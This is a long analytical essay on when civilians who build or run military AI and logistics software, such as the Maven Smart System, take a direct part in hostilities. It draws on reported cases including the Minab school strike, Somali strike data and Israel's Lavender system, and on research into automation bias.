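Supply has always constrained targeting. Markoff served with US Marines near Mosul in 2016, where there were thousands of potential targets and never enough munitions. He told Terrill that deciding whether a target was worth a weapon was "math I was doing in my head". The war with Iran has again raised concerns about American munitions stocks. *Army fires community tackling four ‘capability gaps,’ including magazine depth* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes an official who called for a mix of cheap and advanced weapons, because not every target needs the most advanced one.

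The objection is right about the people who keep the stock records. If affecting the choice of target were enough for direct participation, any storekeeper whose report of a shortage did so would have taken a direct part in hostilities. Melzer avoids this result by holding that an unbroken chain of events between an act and the harm is not sufficient. A clerk who marks X unavailable in the ordinary course of work is in the same legal position whether an officer reads the entry an hour later or an automatic link sends it to the targeting software at once.

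The software can change more for the person who runs it. Near Mosul, Markoff knew which targets he was passing over to save munitions. An officer who sees only the tool's final ranking may never learn that target A would otherwise have come first. A logistics contractor may have determined the trade-off between targets A and B by choosing a setting, such as a rule that keeps the last ten X missiles in reserve. If he chose the setting for general use, his work resembles the headquarters engineer's general tuning of the detector, and on Melzer's reading he keeps his protection from attack. If he changes it to free missiles for tonight's raid, he is helping to carry out that raid.

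Coupling therefore changes the legal relation when it moves a decision about a particular attack to someone who previously only reported or delivered supplies. That decision was always part of the attack, but a logistics worker may now be making it.

Automation can also run from weapons back to supply. Payne and Tan look forward to a time when an artillery battery's firing could automatically trigger a production order at a factory. This would not make the factory's workers participants, because the order would come after the shot and nobody would yet have decided where to fire the replacement shell.

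### The ammunition truck as software

In Melzer's example, a civilian truck driver keeps his protection from attack while taking ammunition from a factory to a port, but almost certainly loses it while delivering ammunition to an active firing position. Logistics software has counterparts to both deliveries.

The factory corresponds to the office where developers build a logistics program. The port corresponds to running the program for general supply, such as forecasting next month's demand or sending missiles to a regional storehouse. The firing position corresponds to using it for a particular operation, either assigning a missile to a mission or sending shells to a battery already in combat.

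Software makes the line between moving supplies and choosing weapons harder to see. An enemy can often use a drone to see whether a truck is at the port or at the front. With software, a contractor may approve a shipment to a storehouse and then assign a missile to a strike within the same minute. His employer's logs would record the difference, but an enemy would find it as hard to detect as a change in the headquarters engineer's tasks.

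Like the truck, a server that tracks ammunition might be a lawful target even if the contractor who maintains it remains protected from direct attack. Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* explains that the threshold for an object's "effective contribution" to military action is fairly low, and that the object's use may relate only indirectly to combat.

Many logistics uses remain plainly on the support side:

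- predicting repairs and ordering parts at a depot
- recording and forecasting general stocks of ammunition, fuel and food
- planning shipments between factories, ports and storehouses
- summarising cargo movements and delays

In each case, someone must still decide to use the supplies in a specific operation. However, the task matters more than the kind of software. A repair program normally belongs on this list, but suppose a civilian uses it to find the faulty part that is keeping an aircraft out of tonight's strike, and a mechanic replaces the part. Both are preparing the aircraft for a specific combat mission, which counts as direct participation under Schmitt's criticality test. Melzer would probably agree, since he counts the people who load the bombs as direct participants. Fuelling the aircraft would be similar, and if the aircraft belonged to another state, this would also raise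 questions about the responsibility of the state that supplied the fuel.

### What the logistics contractor did

The contractor's position depends on whether he did anything for the strike on the launcher. If the strike cell asked for a weapon and he ran the program, checked the missile and aircraft it proposed, and sent the result back, he took a direct part in hostilities while doing so. His work was part of a concrete operation that was likely to destroy the launcher, and he knew its purpose. He was more closely involved than the bomb loaders, whose aircraft may take off without a target.

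If the program instead matched the missile to the aircraft automatically while he was checking a delivery of tyres, then on Melzer's reading he took no direct part, because he performed no specific act for this strike.

A contractor who monitors the program in case it fails falls between these cases. If he is monitoring the assignments for a particular raid, he resembles a lookout at an ambush, who takes a direct part in hostilities even if nothing goes wrong. A contractor at a general help desk does not take a direct part unless the strike cell calls and he fixes the fault so that the attack can proceed.

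The readings mostly agree about assigning the missile. They differ more over the rest of his working day.

| Reading | Assigning the missile and aircraft to this strike | Keeping stock records and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Melzer | Direct | Indirect |
| Schmitt | Direct | Indirect, unless it is integral to attacks that are almost certain to follow soon |
| US *Law of War Manual* | Very probably direct, since it involves a decision about the use of combat power | Uncertain |
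| Israeli Supreme Court | Probably direct, by analogy with supervising the use of weapons | Indirect, as general logistical help |

The American entry is uncertain because the *Manual*'s general standard uses the word "sustain". American forces call logistics "sustainment", so an enemy lawyer who borrowed the standard could apply it to much of the contractor's work. The *Manual*'s protection for workers in distant munitions factories helps the contractor's case, but unlike them he works with current stocks and perhaps beside the troops who will use them. His lawyer would have a much stronger argument under Melzer.

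Making assignments repeatedly could put the contractor in more danger than making any single one. If he matches weapons to targets forty times a day, he is in the same position as an employee who sends target coordinates every working day. On both Melzer's reading and the American one, the enemy might then be entitled to attack him at home or while he is counting tyres. An armed force could avoid much of this danger by having a soldier make every assignment and leaving the stock records to the contractor, provided the software lets someone do one job without the other.

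## One platform for intelligence, planning and strike: Maven Smart System

In Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, analysts examine detections, planners choose weapons and officers order strikes on the same map. This move toward shared software makes it harder to leave stock records to a contractor and weapon assignment to a soldier. Maven is therefore the most likely place to find that the stages of the targeting cycle have merged.

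### From drone video to a permanent programme

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Satellites create the same problem. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Maven's early programs used computer vision to recognise objects in images and mark them for analysts to check.

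The project's founders presented it as intelligence work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led it, had served in Afghanistan, where poor intelligence led American forces to misidentify targets. The Australian magazine Inside Story, reviewing Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, notes that Cukor emphasised intelligence over targeting when he sought backing, although better targeting was "the logical endpoint". The distinction between intelligence support and strikes therefore helped Maven win that backing. Manson interviewed many of the people involved, some anonymously, and much of what the public knows about the programme comes from her book.

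Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main company and built the platform. "Maven" can now mean the whole programme, including its image recognition, or Maven Smart System, which displays the results of that recognition alongside other data. A report that "Maven" found a target may refer to either.

The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this a total of about 80,000 a year later. On March 9, 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a programme of record, an approved purchase with a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

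Feinberg also moved the platform to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which is trying to connect the command systems of all the armed services. Maven began under the department's intelligence office, and from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, ran much of it. With the move, the Pentagon no longer manages Maven mainly as an intelligence tool.

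### From a detection to an order

The Pentagon has demonstrated the platform's workflow in public. If the target were the launcher under the trees, it would go roughly as follows:

1. A computer-vision model finds the launcher in drone video, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.
2. The user checks the label and makes the launcher a target.
3. The platform ranks the aircraft and other units that could attack it, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel.
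4. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result on a live feed.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. According to the Arms Control Association, he said the platform also generates plans of attack that cover the direction of approach and the munitions.

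Officials have shown and described these functions on the record, so there is little doubt that the platform has them. It is less clear how a headquarters uses them in war. The demonstrations follow one user, but in a real strike several people may share the steps, and lawyers or senior commanders may intervene at points that a demonstration skips.

Making the launcher a target, choosing an aircraft and ordering the attack no longer require separate systems or staffs, but they are still three separate acts, no matter who performs them or how quickly. Direct participation depends on a person's acts, so a civilian does not take part in a strike merely by having an account on the platform that someone else used to order it.

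A civilian can, however, move from one kind of act to another on the same screen. Maven Smart System lets users confirm or correct the labels that image-recognition models produce. The labeller might confirm one label to improve the model and the next because the strike cell asked him to. On Melzer's reading, only the second confirmation would be direct participation in hostilities, although both would look the same.

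### Computer vision, data integration and language models

Computer vision, one of three kinds of software in the platform, finds and labels objects. Manson reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. The United States gave Ukraine a basic version in 2022, with mixed results. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hindered it, so the launcher under the trees would have been hard to identify.

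Data integration puts detections on the same map as radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. Unnamed people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Cukor said in 2026 that analysts without such tools had spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Integration also does the most to turn an intelligence tool into a targeting tool, because it connects an object on the map to a unit that can attack it. This does not require advanced AI, and the system will carry an old database entry as readily as a new radar reading.

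Large language models let users ask questions about this material in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude has been used for this since Palantir brought it to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. Palantir's unpublished documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe assistants that work with users' files and a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and plan a response.

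Accounts of what Claude did in the war with Iran differ widely:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents.
- The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but "does not directly create targets".
- The Arms Control Association writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance.
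- The Decoder, repeating earlier reports, credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

None of these four accounts rests on a published military record. The last is the hardest to accept as it stands, because its figure of about 1,000 targets matches the number that American forces struck that day, and many of those were probably already on file. Claude may have retrieved or sorted them rather than found them. The differences between the accounts matter to an officer who has to verify a target, because a summary and a recommendation need different checks. They matter much less to the people who trained Claude, whose work was general, like the home engineer's, so on Melzer's reading they keep their protection under any of the four.

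The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier after a dispute over its contract terms. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS could not determine which of their models, if any, would replace Claude in the platform.

### Twenty people and a thousand targets

The best-known measure of the platform's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the geospatial agency, said the smaller team had done better.

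The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it leaves out people outside the cell who label images, maintain software or prepare target folders. Some of the missing 1,980 jobs may have disappeared, and others may have moved to companies, where civilians do them. A smaller cell could therefore depend on more people whose legal position is uncertain.

An unnamed official at the geospatial agency gave Manson another estimate, that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Such multiples are difficult to use without a description of what the agency timed and what it compared those times with.

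American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven Smart System. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives Central Command's total as 5,500 by March 11. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Israel reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by March 11, and five unnamed people said Israeli forces were also using Maven.

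All of these totals count targets struck, but they do not show how many of the targets AI found or how many people checked them. The White House total averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. Starting the war with a long list of prepared targets would produce that pattern, but commanders also have other reasons to attack hardest at the start.

There is better evidence that much of the list was old. Former officials and others told Albergotti that the United States had compiled targets in Iran over decades. Central Command maintained the list, and military lawyers reviewed it. They also said the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites already on file. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost from The Independent, adds that officials reportedly put hundreds of new locations on potential target lists in the weeks before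 the war. The age of the list does not contradict the officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets, if "identified" means that it helped staff pick from an existing list.

The age of the target list also affects who counts as having taken part. On Melzer's reading, a civilian who updated an Iranian radar site's coordinates in February 2026 for the first day's strikes took part. A civilian who described the same site for a target folder in 2015 did not, even if that person had done most of the analysis.

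By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the list "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The platform could help staff work through a list faster, but that speed was no evidence that finishing the list would win the war.

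### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, while Iranian officials say at least 175.

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

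People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times in March that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as military. Staff should have checked older entries against newer images from the geospatial agency. The inquiry had not yet established why nobody caught the mistake. Investigators also examined whether AI was to blame, and officials thought it unlikely.

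According to later reports, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes this partly to systems that did not exchange data. Maven's supporters promise that it will close this kind of gap, but the platform can combine only the records that someone has connected to it.

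Albergotti concludes that people were at fault and that AI probably would not have made the error. An internet search could have found the school, and software that compares old and new images could have detected the new walls. But under the usual procedure he describes, such software might not have helped. Human reviewers look over targets in the last day or two before a strike and send anything odd for a closer, computer-aided comparison. A reviewer who believes a building is part of a naval base has little reason to request that comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

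Other accounts give AI a larger part. The Arms Control Association describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg reported in October that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The belief that a human made the final call is that of David Petraeus, a retired general, and not a finding of the inquiry. Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

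These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, software that ranks naval targets may well recommend the school. People would then have made the original error and Maven would have passed it on, much as the targeting cycle passed on the clinic's old "barracks" label. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error.

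Whether that happened at Minab remains unknown. The preliminary findings give strong grounds for holding the United States responsible for the strike and for blaming outdated data. They do not establish whether Maven recommended the school as a target, or whether anyone relied on it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in a March 12 letter, which Air Force Times quotes.

The Pentagon has responded mainly by pointing to its investigation, but it had still not published the findings in late November, nearly nine months after the strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. The New York Times reported that President Trump blamed Iran in the first days but said he would accept the inquiry's results. By June, according to Airwars, the United States had said that the attack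 "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not officially admitted harming civilians. The White House has called all 13,000 targets legitimate. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The people who planned and decided on the attack had to verify the target, whether it reached them through Maven, an older list or both.

### Somalia before and after Maven

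Minab is a single case, and the disputed step in it happened out of public view. Namir Shabibi, an investigator who works with Airwars, looked for a wider pattern in an earlier war, the American campaign against the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia. That campaign had been going on for years when, by Manson's account, Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published jointly with The Intercept, compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The figures below are from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is derived from them.

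| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to either, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

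A change in the rules could also explain the difference. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The military also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. The stricter rules covered about 15 of the 24 months before Maven and none of the 24 months after, so Shabibi's comparison is also, in large part, a comparison between two sets of rules.

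Most of the acceleration in strikes also seems to have begun about five months too early for Maven to explain it. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, from early 2018, records 33 strikes in Somalia since July 2017, or around 60 a year, over a period mostly before Maven arrived. Strikes averaged 32 a year in the two years before Maven and about 76 a year in the two years after. The two Airwars counts may not use identical criteria.

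Another weakness is that strikes may be attributed to the wrong country. Several countries carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that an official reference to "international partners" does not necessarily mean the United States. Such errors would distort the comparison if they were more common in one period than in the other.

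Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and does not claim that Maven caused the increase. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. He concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, but Maven could also have had a modest benefit that looser rules outweighed.

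A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no response from the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* sets out the case that AI could check targets faster and more accurately, giving commanders greater assurance about civilian harm. It describes Palantir engineers showing software of this kind at an exhibition. That is a reason to test the claim that Maven protects civilians, but nobody can test it for Somalia without the classified records. Lewis thinks militaries rarely get tools designed to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

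### Which strikes used Maven

Maven's part is unusually clear in the 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

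The software may have correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to conclude that the people in it were a threat, and Barakat disputes that conclusion. Yet without the detection, there might have been no decision to make. If a civilian contractor had checked the detection and passed it to the commander, the contractor would have taken a direct part in hostilities, like the analyst who confirmed the launcher.

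Few strikes can be traced in this detail. In February 2024 American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those Moore had described.

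Those two statements are hard to reconcile. The second may reflect how the military investigates more than what its software records. Airwars read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. But if Central Command cannot say whether Maven helped select a target, it will struggle to say which civilians confirmed the detection, adjusted the model or assigned the weapon. An enemy without access to the system would know even less. The law distinguishes between these people by what each did for a particular strike, and in this case the force that carried out the strike could not reconstruct who did what.

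## Human approval as the dividing line

An armed force that cannot reconstruct what software contributed to a strike can usually still name the officer who approved it. Officials who defend the use of AI in targeting tend to rely on that approval. During the war with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Written out as an argument, the claim runs as follows:

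1. The system only recommends targets.
2. A person decides whether to attack them.
3. Work that comes before someone else's decision to attack is support for the attack, not part of it.
4. Therefore the system, and the people who build and run it, only provide support.

Software can't participate in hostilities, so the conclusion matters only for the people involved. Whether a system only recommends and whether a person really decides are questions of fact, and the answers differ between headquarters. The claim about work done before approval is a legal one, and it is wrong as a general rule.

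### What a recommendation contains

Wolf (2025) points out in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that a decision support system, by definition, leaves the final decision to a person. Every such system therefore only recommends, but this does not show how much the person has left to decide. The best-known examples of such systems are the Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

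The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli military said it rapidly extracts intelligence and produces a recommendation for a human researcher, whose own identification is meant to match the recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the fighting of May 2021 the system produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked half of them.

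Lavender proposes people as targets. Most public knowledge of it comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*. According to Wolf's summary of the article, the system reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed everyone above a threshold as an operative of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said it flagged as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

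That total depended on where the army set the threshold and whom it counted as an operative. One officer told Abraham that when the army used a broader definition, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Anyone who reviewed one of those names received a recommendation that already reflected someone else's judgment about whether Israel could lawfully attack such people.

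In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, argue that turning complex assessments into numerical thresholds steers commanders towards the machine's choices. Software also steers a decision by what it leaves out. If it misses the families living in a building, the officer gets no warning to accept or reject, and approves an attack on what appears to be an empty building.

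### Twenty seconds per person

According to Abraham's sources, officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged before authorising a bombing. They mainly checked that the person was male, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and found that roughly 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data each time. If the error rate of roughly 10 percent held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had little or no connection to an armed group. The other 90 percent would also include some people who were not lawful targets if affiliation covered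 those with no fighting role, such as police officers.

The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Wolf reports that Israel also argues that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets just as they would without the software. Wolf uses the reported facts as an illustration without assuming they are true.

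Later reporting supports part of each account. Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel Built an ‘AI Factory’ for War*, published in The Washington Post in December 2024, described a rule requiring two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. That rule fits the military's insistence on separate verification. But two people familiar with the practice told Dwoskin that the army reduced the requirement to one piece when the war began, and a soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the predictions.

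The military's denial and the officers' accounts conflict less over what the software did than over how people used it. A database that cross-references intelligence becomes a list of people to attack if a unit treats it as one. Written directives are good evidence of what analysts were supposed to do, but weaker evidence of what they did under pressure in October 2023. The accounts of six unnamed officers can't establish how every unit worked, but they are detailed and consistent enough to make it unsafe to assume that the people who approved targets exercised their own judgement.

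### Automation bias

A reviewer with more than 20 seconds may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event that was visible on the instruments, the students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without it.

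In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission in which participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemy or civilian. Participants then saw one of the images again without the mark, identified it, and chose whether to fire. They then received a robot's assessment, which the researchers had set at random, and could change their minds. The researchers ran the experiment with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot's assessment contradicted theirs, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

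The participants had no training in image analysis, and the images disappeared too quickly for anyone to be sure of them. A professional with a clear picture and a second source would probably resist bad advice better. But the participants had an advantage over Lavender's reviewers, because they formed their own view before they received the machine's advice.

Experience with AI seems to help against automation bias, although not steadily. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave an officer more trusting than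 no course. How readily people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the aid was described as highly competent or well tested.

AI companies learn little about this problem from their own tests. Shoker and Dorsey note that companies mostly evaluate their models in static, controlled settings, whereas an analyst works under time pressure inside a hierarchy. They want evaluators to test the whole system, including the data, the screen, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. If a model is 90 percent accurate in laboratory tests, the process that uses it may be much more or much less accurate, depending on how reviewers handle the model's errors.

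### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets. At 20 seconds each, one person can review them all in about five and a half hours. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 hours. If 10 percent of the nominations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 wrong targets remain among the 950 approved, or one in nineteen.

This calculation assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors at either speed, so the extra 494 hours of careful review would save nobody. But a quick check of each person's sex would catch far fewer than half, since most people wrongly identified as male fighters are men. Suppose the quick check catches 10 of the 100 errors and the full review catches 80. The full review then reduces the number of wrong targets from 90 to 20, and takes about seven extra hours of work for each wrong target removed.

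Fifty analysts could do the 500 hours of work in one ten-hour day, and the 20-person targeting cell in the American Scarlet Dragon exercises could do it in 25 hours each. That cell would have been too slow on the first day of the war with Iran. But the attacking force chose the date and knew most of its targets in advance, so it had time to review them beforehand, and the shortage of hours was partly the result of its own planning.

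Review can change an attack as well as allow or stop it, and the arithmetic omits this even with realistic catch rates. An analyst with half an hour may find that a building's military use ended years ago, or that a school's classes finish at noon. The officer can then drop the target, wait until the afternoon or choose a smaller weapon. Reviewers who see several errors of the same kind can have the software corrected before it nominates another thousand targets.

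More time helps only if the reviewer has something new to look at. If all the evidence on the screen comes from one old database entry, as with the clinic listed as a barracks, another half-hour will not reveal the mistake. A reviewer also needs the authority to say no without having to justify every refusal to a commander who wants more targets.

### Why a later decision does not turn earlier work into support

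Even if a well-informed officer spends half an hour on every target and rejects many of them, it does not follow that everyone else only supports the strike.

Under the approaches of Melzer, Schmitt, the Pentagon's manual and the Israeli Supreme Court, a civilian observer who radios a tank's position to an artillery battery would not keep full protection from attack, even though the battery's commander might decline to fire. A later decision by another person is therefore not enough to make earlier work indirect. The same applies to the contract analyst who confirmed the launcher, however carefully the officer checked his work.

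The premise does draw on an established legal principle. In many domestic legal systems, one person's free and informed act can break the chain of causation between someone else's earlier act and the harm. Melzer's one-step rule has a similar effect for munitions workers.

His "integral part" rule defeats the premise. The analyst did the work so that the officer could decide, so the officer's approval does not interrupt that work from outside. One can therefore ask whether the later decision creates an operation or is made within one already under way. When a commander first decides to use the home engineer's model in a campaign, the engineer has long since finished designing it, and there is not yet a strike that her work could be part of. By the time the officer approves the attack on the launcher, the strike cell is already pursuing it with the analyst's help.

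Removing the officer would not change the engineer's position either. If a company built her model into a missile that selected its own targets, she would still have done general design work before anyone planned a strike. The person who activated the missile for a particular mission would take a direct part. Human approval therefore fails as a test of direct participation, because the analyst takes a direct part even when an officer approves the strike, and the engineer does not, even when nobody approves it.

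### Precautions and responsibility

Human approval is very important to the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify a target. Wolf thinks this rule is probably customary law in all armed conflicts, in which case it would also bind Israel, Iran and the United States. States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer working through a list of people asleep in their homes usually has more time to verify a target than a gunner under fire, who may have only seconds.

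The duty also covers people who plan. Wolf finds that legal discussion has concentrated on the final human operator, especially on the operator's time, knowledge and biases, and argues that precautions must apply at every stage of using the software. He distinguishes five stages. For a system like Lavender, checks that do not depend on the last reviewer might look like this:

| Stage | Example of a choice | Possible check |
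|---|---|---|
| Deciding which class of people is a lawful target | Whether police officers count as Hamas operatives | Lawyers define the class before anyone sets a threshold |
| Choosing a method of classification | Scoring by software or reading of files by analysts | Staff try both on the same people and compare errors |
| Choosing the features to use | Phone contacts and shared group chats | Staff drop features that relatives and neighbours would share |
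| Classifying individuals | The score at which someone becomes a target | Analysts test regular samples and raise the threshold if errors increase |
| Identifying and locating the person | Whether the person carrying the phone is the one on file | A separate source confirms who is there |

Some of these checks take little effort per target. A lawyer who rules once that ordinary police officers are civilians may prevent hundreds of wrongful nominations, which no reviewer with 20 seconds could do. The final review is still necessary, because only someone looking at the particular attack can notice a wedding next door.

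Shoker and Dorsey argue that better software can also make the duty more demanding, because technology that makes additional precautions feasible can raise the standard by which others judge an attack. They cite a Pentagon report that says its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a layer of civilian information for Maven, along with an AI assistant. In an Army exercise, these reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent. Nobody outside the Pentagon has verified the figure, and it measures speed, not accuracy. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine over 2025. If the tools work, American commanders will find it harder to argue that checking for civilians was not feasible.

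An officer's approval also helps identify who is responsible, but it does not make a conviction likely. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and an officer who sincerely believed a wrong recommendation may have had neither. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in a case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. That standard might cover a commander who knew that one target nomination in ten was wrong and still allowed 20-second checks. The state remains responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces whichever officer was at fault.

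The reviewer may get too much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. A lieutenant with 20 seconds to review each name fits the description. The commander who set that limit also planned the attack, so Article 57 applies to the choice of limit as much as to the lieutenant's decisions.

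### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 issued in January 2023 says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service has explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of each one. The directive does not require that a human always decide, though American officials often cite it as proof that one will.

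The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most new types twice, before formal development and again before forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

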